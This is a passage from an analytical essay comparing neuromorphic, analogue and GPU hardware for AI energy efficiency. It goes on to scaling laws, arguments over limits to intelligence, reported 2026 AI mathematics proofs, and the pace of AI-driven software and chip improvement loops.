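| 3 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 | Silent |
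| 4 | 0.62 | 0.4 | 1.02 | Fires and resets to 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent |

If the spikes came ten milliseconds apart, the voltage would never rise above about 0.61 and the neuron would never fire.

Suppose 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others. An ordinary network does a million multiplications and additions per step. If a brain-inspired chip uses spiking neurons and only 2% of them fire in a step, it does 20,000 additions and no multiplications, because a spike is either there or not.

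But one spike carries little information, so a spiking network often needs many steps to reach an answer. After 50 steps at 2%, it has done a million additions, and it saves energy only because an addition uses less than a multiplication. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which running such a system longer brings its energy use closer to that of a conventional network, while stopping early saves energy but loses some accuracy.

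The savings from spiking networks can shrink as models get larger. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that a spiking version of attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, saves 85% in the smallest version of GPT-2 tested but 65% in the largest, because larger versions need more time steps.

Spiking saves the most when the data contain little activity. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) finds that the gains are most dependable in always-on sensors. For example, a camera that reports only changes sends almost nothing while pointed at an empty corridor.

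### Memory beside the arithmetic

Moving a number often takes far more energy than calculating with it. If N neurons each connect to N others, there are N² connection strengths, or weights. A square memory holding them has sides proportional to N, so the energy to fetch them all grows roughly as N³. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that spreading small memories across the chip reduces this to N², because each weight stays close to the circuit that uses it.

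IBM's NorthPole chip has 256 cores, each with its own memory. Together they read 13 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for NVIDIA's GB300. The cores hold only 192 megabytes in total, so NorthPole can read all of its memory about 68,000 times a second, while a GB300 can read its 288 gigabytes 28 times. A language model needs fast reading when it serves one user, but it would take 1,500 NorthPoles to hold as much data as one GB300.

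NorthPole multiplies ordinary 8-, 4- and 2-bit numbers instead of using spikes. Like NorthPole, the chip company Groq relies on fast on-chip memory, but it does so without copying the brain. Of the three borrowed features, local memory is the easiest for designers of ordinary chips to adopt.

### Multiplying with currents

Analogue chips go further by doing the arithmetic inside the memory. The usual design is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at every crossing. Each resistor stores a weight as its conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. The inputs are voltages on the rows of the grid.

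The current through a resistor is its voltage times its conductance (Ohm's law), and currents that flow into the same wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law). If two rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and the resistors joining them to a column have conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens, the resistors pass 0.2 and 0.6 microamps. The column therefore delivers 0.8 microamps, which is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3. A second column with conductances of 1 and 4 microsiemens delivers 0.9 microamps at the same time. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 does a million multiplications at once without moving any of the weights, which are stored as conductances.

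Noise limits the precision of analog calculation. A current consists of separate charged particles, and if about n of them arrive, the number varies by roughly √n. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, and telling them apart takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. For the 16 levels of a 4-bit number, 256 particles are enough. Each extra bit quadruples the energy needed, whereas the energy of a digital multiplication grows only with the square of the number of bits.

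By this rough estimate, an analogue array using 0.1 electronvolts per particle, Cannell's figure for the brain, could do about 10¹⁵ eight-bit multiplications per joule. That is about the same as the limit Ho and colleagues calculated for digital CMOS at that precision. With 4-bit numbers, the analogue array could do about 2 × 10¹⁷, some 50 times the digital limit for 4-bit numbers. In theory, analogue chips could therefore be far more energy-efficient than ordinary ones, but only for work that tolerates low precision.

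Real arrays are far from that limit. The rest of the computer is digital, so circuits have to convert the inputs to voltages and the currents back to numbers. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* notes that this conversion can dominate the energy use if only part of a model fits on the arrays. The resistors also differ from one another, and many change over time. In phase-change memory, a common choice, a typical cell can lose about 40% of its conductance between one second and one day after programming. A chip can correct for the average drift, but each cell drifts at its own rate.

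In 2023, IBM researchers tested one of the most complete analogue chips. It had 35 million phase-change cells, recognised speech, and did up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. NVIDIA's Rubin does 8 to 10 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit numbers and 15 to 19 trillion with 4-bit numbers, so the newest GPUs have roughly caught up.

More recent claims are hard to compare with GPUs:

- A chip made from molybdenum disulphide, which Rambler reported on in May 2026, uses up to 90% less energy to multiply a vector by a matrix. The comparison is with the same kind of array run in the usual way.
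- Cambridge researchers have built a memristor, a resistor that remembers its setting, which switches with about a millionth of the current that conventional oxide types need. The 70% saving in IO+'s *New brain-like chip could slash AI energy use by 70%* (2026) is a projection for AI systems that might use it.
- A Peking University chip was up to 478 times as fast as an NVIDIA A100, according to Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*. The task was modelling brain structures, and the A100 dates from 2020.

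### Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2

Intel's Loihi 2 is the best-known spiking chip. Each chip can hold up to a million neurons, and the largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, combines 1,152 chips. Intel reported in 2024 that Hala Point did 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on conventional neural networks. That would still be more energy-efficient than Rubin at the same precision.

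The test conditions in the small print weaken the claim. Intel had removed 90% of the test network's connections, only 10% of its neurons were active at a time, and its input was random noise. Hala Point can process about 380 trillion connections a second, or 760 trillion operations if each connection counts as a multiplication and an addition. Intel's headline speed is 20,000 trillion operations a second, so the chips must have skipped at least 96% of the operations counted. Skipping work is a real saving if the network still gives good answers, but Intel's test couldn't show whether it did because the input was noise.

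Hala Point is also far less efficient than the brain. It has 128 billion synapses, so matching the brain's 10¹⁴ would take about 780 such machines, which would draw two megawatts, or 100,000 times the brain's power. Intel says the system can run its neurons 20 times faster than a brain does, but that would still leave a gap of about 5,000-fold. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes China's Darwin Monkey, which has over two billion neurons but only 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2,000 watts.

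The largest measured savings come from very small tasks. In *All On-Board* (2026), a Loihi 2 chip learned to balance a pole on a moving cart using less than a thousandth of the energy a laptop processor used. The laptop processor drew about 43 watts throughout, far more than such a simple task needs. A microcontroller would be a fairer comparison, and the result is weak evidence about large AI models.

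SpiNNaker2, from Dresden and Manchester, is more flexible. It has 152 small processors that simulate neurons in software, plus circuits for ordinary neural networks. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured efficiency of up to 2.77 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. The H100's rated efficiency is about the same and Rubin's is around three times as high, though SpiNNaker2 uses an older 22-nanometre process.

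Scholze and colleagues also ran single layers of ordinary networks on SpiNNaker2 and on an A100. The results depended on how much work the GPU could do at once:

| Task, with 8-bit numbers | SpiNNaker2 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small layer, one input at a time | 0.064 millijoules, 0.11 milliseconds | 1.3 millijoules, 0.012 milliseconds |
| Large product of two matrices | 17 millijoules, 24.5 milliseconds | 4.2 millijoules, 0.034 milliseconds |

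The A100 drew more than 100 watts even for the small layer, which left most of its circuits nearly idle. It was 720 times as fast on the large product, the kind of work that dominates AI training, and used a quarter of the energy.

Neuromorphic chips don't always outperform ordinary ones, even at simulating the brain. *Constructive community race* (2025) compares machines on a standard model of a small patch of cortex, and an ordinary GPU used less energy per spike arrival than the first SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine.

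### Language models on neuromorphic chips

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Zhu and colleagues adapted a language model for Loihi 2. The model has 370 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each weight is −c, 0 or c, so the chip can add, subtract or skip inputs instead of multiplying. They ran one block of the model on a chip and estimated how the full model would perform.

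By that estimate, Loihi 2 generates 41.5 tokens a second at 0.4 joules each. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for robots and cameras, generated about 15 tokens a second at 0.7 to 1.2 joules each with models of similar size. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a related result in which energy use was up to ten times lower, also compared with small GPUs.

An H100 running the same model used 10 joules per token, about 25 times as much as Loihi 2, but it was almost idle, generating only 13 tokens a second. In a test at IBM, an H100 generated 406 tokens a second for one user from a model eight times as large. Scaling that result in proportion to model size gives about 0.2 joules per token, half of Loihi 2's figure. The scaling is rough, because IBM's model had 4-bit weights and small models use GPUs less efficiently, but I doubt Loihi 2 would keep its 25-fold advantage if the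 H100 ran better software.

Even in the test by Abreu and colleagues, the H100 outperformed Loihi 2 at reading a prompt, where a GPU can process many tokens together. With 16,000 tokens, the H100 was 13 times as fast and used a quarter of the energy.

In a test that gave each chip one input at a time, SpiNNaker2 ran a small language model on 65 millijoules per inference, compared with 1.19 joules on an A100, but took eight times as long. Other promising figures are calculated rather than measured. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write several tokens at once, estimates energy per token from the number of operations and memory transfers.

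NorthPole provides the strongest results. Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, ran a model with 3 billion parameters on 16 of the chips and compared them with several GPUs:

| Chip | Users at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 28 | 1.0 | 42 |
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
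| H100 | 16 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| A100 | 64 | 20 | 8 |
| L4 (a low-power GPU) | 64 | 46 | 19 |

IBM's headline claim that NorthPole is 73 times as energy-efficient holds against an H100 GPU serving one user. NorthPole is 9 times as efficient as an H100 serving 16 users, and 2.2 times as efficient as an L4 GPU. These ratios are probably too high, because IBM used a fixed power figure for each GPU regardless of how busy it was. NorthPole's speed is still impressive, since GPUs reach their best efficiency only by making each user wait longer.

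The energy advantage shrinks further with a larger model. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used 84 cards to run a model with 8 billion parameters. It produced about 10,300 tokens a second and drew 10 kilowatts, including its servers and fans, or about one token per joule. An H100 GPU would get about 0.9 tokens per joule, assuming that IBM's own result for an H100 with 16 users scales with model size and that the server doubles the GPU's power use.

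Rubin would do better than an H100, because it reads memory more than six times as fast for about three times the power. It could in theory read that model's 4-bit weights in 0.2 milliseconds. NorthPole took 2.8 milliseconds per token, so NorthPole may not keep even its lead in speed.

NorthPole's advantage in image recognition has shrunk in the same way. In 2023 it processed 25 times as many images per joule as NVIDIA's V100, according to The Next Platform. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts its advantage over the H100 at up to fivefold. Rubin's rated 8-bit efficiency is about three times the H100's, which would reduce NorthPole's advantage to less than twofold. But IBM makes NorthPole in a 12-nanometre process like the V100's, and a version in a modern process would be much more efficient.

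### What holds the approach back

Training is harder with spikes because it relies on gradients. If a neuron has a threshold of 1 and reaches 0.90, raising a weight enough to bring the neuron to 0.95 still doesn't make it fire. Its output changes only at the threshold, where it jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers usually replace the jump with a smooth slope during training, or train an ordinary network and convert it to a spiking one.

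Some methods train on the neuromorphic chip itself. With one that calculates gradients from spike times, SpiNNaker2 used 31% as much energy per training step as an RTX 4070, a gaming GPU. But nobody has trained a large language model this way. NorthPole runs only models that have already been trained, so it still depends on GPUs. IBM needed eight H100 GPUs for up to two weeks to adapt the 8-billion-parameter model to low precision.

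Limited memory is an obstacle for nearly every design. With the 8-billion-parameter model, NorthPole could serve 28 users at once if each conversation had 2,048 tokens, but only 14 if it had 4,096. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a 120-billion-parameter model would need 440 cards in two racks. At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need nearly 3,700 cards, while two GB300s could hold its weights in 4-bit form.

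Little software exists for these chips. SpiNNaker2's software supports only some of the layer types AI developers use, and it can't yet use the chip's external memory for spiking networks. The largest SpiNNaker2 machine, in Dresden, has 35,000 chips, but its builders are still developing the software to run it. Moving data on and off a chip can also cancel the energy savings. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a SpiNNaker2 chip used less than a millijoule to run a simulation, far less than a CPU or GPU. But it used 10 to 100 times as much energy as they did to load and unload data.

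Finally, AI developers design their models for GPUs, which are suited to large, regular blocks of arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips do best with sparse, irregular work. Models may be becoming sparser, which would suit these chips. Some now activate only a few of their many parts for each token, and Scholze and colleagues expect sparser models to benefit SpiNNaker2. But GPU makers copy ideas that work, as they have with 4-bit numbers. Neuromorphic designers are also relying less strictly on spikes. Paul Detterer of the research centre imec says in IO+'s *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026) that imec's early spiking chips were very efficient but had few applications, and that its newer ones combine spiking with more general circuits.

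### Aimone's two claims

In *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017), James Aimone, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at Sandia, considered whether brain-inspired computing could replace Moore's law. He argued that neural hardware stays within the ordinary theory of computing. It offers polynomial trade-offs between energy, space and time, but not the exponential speedups possible with quantum computers.

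A single processor needs about N² steps to multiply a vector by a matrix with N rows and N columns. An analogue grid needs one step but N² resistors, so it saves time by using more space. Any ordinary computer could still do the same calculation.

Sandia's later work fits this description. In *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), researchers used Loihi 2 to solve the kind of equations engineers use for stress and heat. For a problem of fixed size, doubling the number of cores nearly halved the time, up to several hundred cores. Adding more cores beyond that brought no further speedup. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026) cites Aimone as reporting that neuromorphic systems also excel at random sampling. These uses are valuable, but ordinary computers can handle all of them.

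Aimone saw that a one-time gain in efficiency would not replace Moore's law, which kept delivering new gains for decades. Feldman (2016) had made a similar point in *Down to the Wire for Moores Law*, describing neuromorphic and quantum computing as technologies rather than technology paths.

He also claimed that the lasting growth could come from neuroscience. Better computers help researchers record more neurons and learn how the brain computes, and the resulting algorithms improve computers again. He expected a series of advances, from networks that handle time to ones modelled on the brain's systems for memory, planning and self-organisation. One possible measure of progress was how little data an algorithm needs to learn.

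So far this hasn't happened. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also appeared in 2017, but it came from machine translation research rather than new findings about the brain. AI has since improved enormously, mostly through more computing power, more data and better engineering. Aimone had noted that deep learning drew on neuroscience from the middle of the twentieth century. He remains hopeful, writing in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that true brain-inspired algorithms are "right around the corner". People still learn many things from far less data than AI does, so there is probably more to learn from the brain. But an algorithm based on what we learn might run just as well on a GPU.

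### What a factor of ten or a hundred would change

If neuromorphic chips eventually did the work of GPUs with a tenth of the energy, that tenfold gain in efficiency would equal 7 to 10 years of progress in ordinary AI chips, whose efficiency has doubled every two to three years. A hundredfold gain would equal 13 to 20 years. But the compute used to train frontier models has been growing fivefold a year, which would use up the tenfold gain in 17 months and the hundredfold gain in less than three years.

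Data centres would save less money than these factors suggest. By Ho and colleagues' figures, electricity adds only about a tenth to the price of an H100 over five years. Cutting its energy use tenfold would therefore save about 8% of the combined cost, and cutting it a hundredfold only 9%. The gain matters more where power is scarce. With chips ten times as efficient, a one-gigawatt site could do ten times as much computing, but its owner would have to pay for ten times as much hardware. Neuromorphic chips would need to be cheap as well as efficient, and their large on-chip memories make it difficult to keep the price down.

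Energy is often the main limit for battery-powered devices such as drones, hearing aids and household robots. A GB300 draws about 1,400 watts and can do roughly as much arithmetic as Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. A hundredfold gain in energy efficiency would cut that to 14 watts, which a mobile robot could carry. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* also describes such devices as a more promising use than replacing the GPUs in data centres.

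The same gain would do little to make AGI affordable in a data centre. If an AGI needed 100 GB300s, their electricity would cost about $120,000 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chips themselves would cost about $840,000 a year if they lasted five years.

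## Does a limit on computing power limit what AI can do?

More computing power makes language models better in a regular way, though each improvement costs much more than the last. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the average error in predicting the next token. The error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the error that no model could avoid, because people's writing is never fully predictable. The other two terms are avoidable error, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

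The team's main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Ten times the compute pays for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data. Taking that step three times gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Avoidable error | Total error | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 0.247 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
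| 6 × 10²⁴ | 0.175 | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.124 | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 0.088 | 1.78 | 16.9% |

Each step cuts the avoidable error by 29%, so halving it takes about a hundred times the compute. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the data in 2024, and with their constants each step would reduce the error by about a third. The compute in the last row is roughly what Grok 4's training run used, and far more than Hoffmann's team used for any model it tested.

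These changes look tiny, but many tokens are easy for any model, so much of the gain has to come from harder ones, such as the last line of a calculation. Test scores change more visibly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which scores follow an S-curve as compute multiplies. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute triples a model's odds of answering correctly. Its score then rises from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The four steps together take 10,000 times the compute. This pattern is behind Dettmers's claim that linear progress needs exponential resources. If budgets stopped growing, each tenfold increase in compute would take about four times as long as it does now.

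### Getting more from the same chips

A scaling law holds for one way of building and training models, and a better method gets better results from the same amount of computing. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the computing, researchers say that effective compute has tripled, even though the chips are the same. Cleaner or more instructive training data can also increase effective compute.

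Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly such gains make AI cheaper. They calculated the cost of running models on three tests between April 2024 and late 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price per token on the market. For the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Cheaper hardware and competition accounted for part of that fall. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so their prices stay close to costs. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms cut the price by a factor of about three a year.

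The estimate is rough, and there was too little data for the programming test to rule out the possibility of no progress. But threefold a year is much faster than the 30% to 50% a year by which chips improve. At that rate, a fixed level of ability would become ten times cheaper about every two years even if chips never improved again. The cost of using the best models has not fallen in the same way. Running a full test on new models cost as much as before or more, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

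Some of this progress depends on scale. The price of the highest scores on one science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that one reason may be distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Distillation lowers the price of an ability, but someone must first pay to train the large model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it used R1's answers to train a model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size. The small model solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error instead solved 47%.

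The advantage of a better algorithm may also appear only at large scale. Suppose avoidable error falls as C^−0.10 with an old method and as C^−0.15 with a new one, where C is compute measured in multiples of the amount at which the two methods perform equally well. The old method needs C^1.5 to match the new method at C, so the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of √C. That factor is 10 when C is 100 and 1,000 when C is a million.

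A team led by Gundlach found in 2025 that the transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grows with compute. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. By testing improvements one at a time on small models and surveying other studies, the team could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. If training runs stopped growing, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too.

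Developers can also use more computing for each answer. Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and they can try a problem many times. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, in 100 attempts and 99% in 460. A small model can sometimes match a larger one this way, but scores again rise only with the logarithm of the computing used.

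### Walsh, Yampolskiy and Hutter

Even unlimited computing power might not be enough for a singularity. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gave six arguments, and Yampolskiy answered each in *The Singularity May Be Near*:

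| Argument | Walsh | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog | A dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess | With thousands of years of training it might |
| Anthropocentric | Human intelligence is no special tipping point | It may be, because a person can in principle carry out any program |
| Meta-intelligence | Skill at a task isn't skill at improving oneself | A superintelligence would be better at AI research too, but this is probably the strongest objection |
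| Diminishing returns | If each gain is half the last, intelligence never more than doubles | Shrinking gains can add up without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does |
| Limits of intelligence | Physics or complexity may set a ceiling | The ceiling may be too far away to matter |
| Computational complexity | Faster machines can't keep up with the hardest problems | A superintelligence doesn't have to solve them |

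Walsh is right that speed alone isn't intelligence. Hutter adds that if a mind and its whole environment ran twice as fast, the mind would notice no difference. But AI developers have used much of their extra compute to build larger networks and train them on more data, which does more than make the same system run faster.

If human intelligence is nothing special, a limit on intelligence is unlikely to lie just above it. Walsh accepts that people may be far from any such limit but sees little reason why they must be. Yampolskiy's defence of the idea that human intelligence is a tipping point is weak, because ENIAC could also have run any program with enough memory.

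Both writers chose examples of diminishing returns that suited their arguments. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, but it takes 12,367 terms to reach 10 and about 272 million to reach 20. An AI that improved at that rate would, in practice, stall. Only evidence about AI research can show how quickly the gains shrink.

Hutter asks whether intelligence has an upper bound at all. He and Shane Legg defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it with a weighted sum:

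Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

For each environment, V is the agent's expected score, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count the most. The total lies between 0 and 1, so intelligence can't grow without limit by this measure. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible total, but no computer can run it exactly.

An upper bound on a measure of intelligence, I, is little guide to what AI can do, because the bound depends on the scale. Hutter notes that changing the scale from I to 1/(1 − I) turns a slow approach to 1 into a rise to infinity. How far people are below the bound matters more. Hutter doubts that they are close to it but can't rule it out.

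Games suggest that the answer depends on the task. An attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly. In draughts, researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and the champion Marion Tinsley was already close to perfect, losing fewer than ten games in over 40 years. In chess, Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, while the best programs are rated around 3600. If the two scales are comparable, Carlsen could expect to score about two points in 100 games against such a program, which may itself be far from perfect. Science and engineering are much more complicated than chess, so there is probably even more room to outperform people in those fields.

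### Problems that stay hard

Walsh also argued that even approximate methods fail on some problems. An AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, published by OpenAI in October 2026, supports this. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns a network in which each point gets one of many colours. Every link has a rule that matches the colours at its two ends one to one, so that red at one end might require blue at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing one point's colour determines the colours of all the points connected to it. But if the best colouring obeys only 99% of the rules, finding one that obeys even 1% can be NP-hard when there are enough colours.

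The result limits what efficient algorithms can do for many practical problems. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than a standard method gives is NP-hard. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient method that always reaches at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee more, whether a GPU or a mathematician carries it out.

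This limit is far above human level. A superintelligence would be unable to solve some problems well, but people can't solve them well either. People also have no method that guarantees more than 87.8%. Programs usually do much better than the guarantee, which has to hold even for the worst possible network. The record route through Sweden was within 0.01% of the best possible length.

Researchers can also be wrong about where such limits lie, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis the same month showed. Trying every setting of the n yes-or-no variables in a 3-SAT problem takes 2ⁿ steps, while a method from 1985 takes about 1.62ⁿ. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, quotes the new result in simplified form. For any ε above zero, some algorithm needs only about 2^(εn) steps, multiplied by a fixed power of the input's length and a constant. With 1,000 variables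 and ε = 0.01, the exponential part shrinks from about 10²⁰⁹ under the 1985 method to about 1,000.

However, the constant and the power both depend on ε and may be enormous. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, expects the refutation to have immediate consequences for almost no one, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). His colleague Ryan Williams thinks it could make computing much more efficient in many fields. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that, a month after the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass used ChatGPT to help them produce an elementary refutation of only 18 pages.

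Another result on Aaronson's list is more directly relevant to AI. OpenAI's model found a way to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. GPUs normally use about n³ steps for the multiplications in neural networks. A practical version would make every existing AI chip more useful, but earlier record-holding methods were too slow at any realistic size, and this one may be too.

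### Weather, missing data and slow experiments

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so tiny measurement errors eventually ruin any forecast. Large-scale errors in weather forecasts double roughly every two days. Measuring the atmosphere ten times as precisely would therefore extend a forecast by nearly a week, the time it takes errors to double about 3.3 times. Errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster, so meteorologists think detailed forecasts can never reach much beyond two weeks.

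Useful weather forecasts already reach about ten days ahead, so present technology is close to this limit, which is far beyond what a person could predict without computers. Within the limit, AI has greatly reduced the computing needed to make a forecast. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip, and it was more accurate than the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures tested. A superintelligence couldn't forecast the rain on a particular day next year, but it could still design better flood defences.

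Missing information is a more general obstacle. Hutter argues that if a mind speeds up and the world around it doesn't, new observations seem to the mind to arrive more slowly, so it has more time to think about each one. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person's would experience a five-year medical trial as 5,000 years of waiting. Extra thought during the wait would probably bring less and less benefit.

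An intelligent AI can shorten the wait for experimental results by choosing better experiments. Suppose 10% of patients die without a drug. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group to show that a drug lowers this to 8%. If a better drug lowered it to 5%, they would need about 430 in each group. Recruiting them would take less time, but the researchers would still have to wait for the outcomes.

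Experiments limit how fast science can advance, but existing data contain more than people have found in them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, then used it to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics needs no experiments, and AI has advanced further there than almost anyone expected. In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, lie on one line. Claude failed, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it proved that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t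 just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code proves the right statement and checked the proof with several independent programs. Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

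Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge had worked with Claude for about six weeks, suggesting directions while Claude developed arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He doesn't yet understand the whole proof.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was one of 372 groups of results that it released on October 6. OpenAI began training the model on August 28, and within 24 days the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model tried about 4,000 problems, according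 to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each group of results took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, counting the failures. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to the same article.

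These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI needs exotic hardware to surpass people. OpenAI doesn't name the chips it used, but nobody has trained a frontier model on quantum or neuromorphic hardware, so they were almost certainly GPUs or similar chips. The limits Walsh describes didn't stop AI from solving problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. His article also quotes Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, on a "complexity brake", the idea that each further advance in understanding needs more specialised knowledge and so comes more slowly. AI has overcome any such brake for now, at least in mathematics.

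The proofs don't show that AI could have come this far without growth in computing. The three hours of ChatGPT Pro don't include the computing OpenAI used to train the model. The proofs also don't show how well AI will do where answers are hard to check. Lean can reject a wrong proof automatically, which lets a model practise and try again without human help, but no program can do the same for a business plan or a theory of history.

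Even in mathematics, explaining the results has lagged behind finding them. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that OpenAI's paper was impossible to read without AI help. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's proof seemed completely different to him at first glance.

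Physical work combines several of these difficulties. A robot has to act in real time, and it can't learn from its mistakes as easily as a program that writes proofs. Training data are also scarce. In November 2025 the company Generalist announced a robot model that had learned from about 270,000 hours of recorded handling of objects, roughly the waking hours of a 46-year-old. A large language model might learn from 10 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 500 million hours to read. Better simulations and more robots can narrow that gap, but building the robots takes factories, materials and time. AI could therefore surpass people at most intellectual work well before it can do a plumber's job.

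## Could AI keep improving itself without much better chips?

An AI that is good at mathematics and programming can help build its successor. Whether this sets off the intelligence explosion that Good expected depends on how quickly each improvement leads to the next. In their estimate for the research institute Forethought, Davidson and colleagues distinguish a software loop, in which AI finds better training methods and programs, from loops in chip design and chip production.

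| Loop | What one round involves | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finding an improvement, testing it and often training a new model | Days to months |
| Chip design | Designing a chip, making it and installing it | Two to three years |
| Chip production | Building data centres, power plants and chip factories | Two to five years |

A faster program can go into use the day it is written. A better training method usually needs a new training run, which can also be quick. At 30% of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about 13 days. Hardware takes longer to improve because much of the delay comes from physical production. Even if AI could design a chip in a week, a factory would still need several months to turn blank wafers into finished processors.

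Cannell argues that retraining would take too long for an explosion within hours or days. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he assumes that each level of ability beyond the human one takes about ten times as much training compute as the last. On fixed hardware, Colossus 2's training time would then grow from 13 days to four months for the next level, and to three and a half years for the one after. To keep improving on the same chips, an AI would therefore need to find methods that use less compute.

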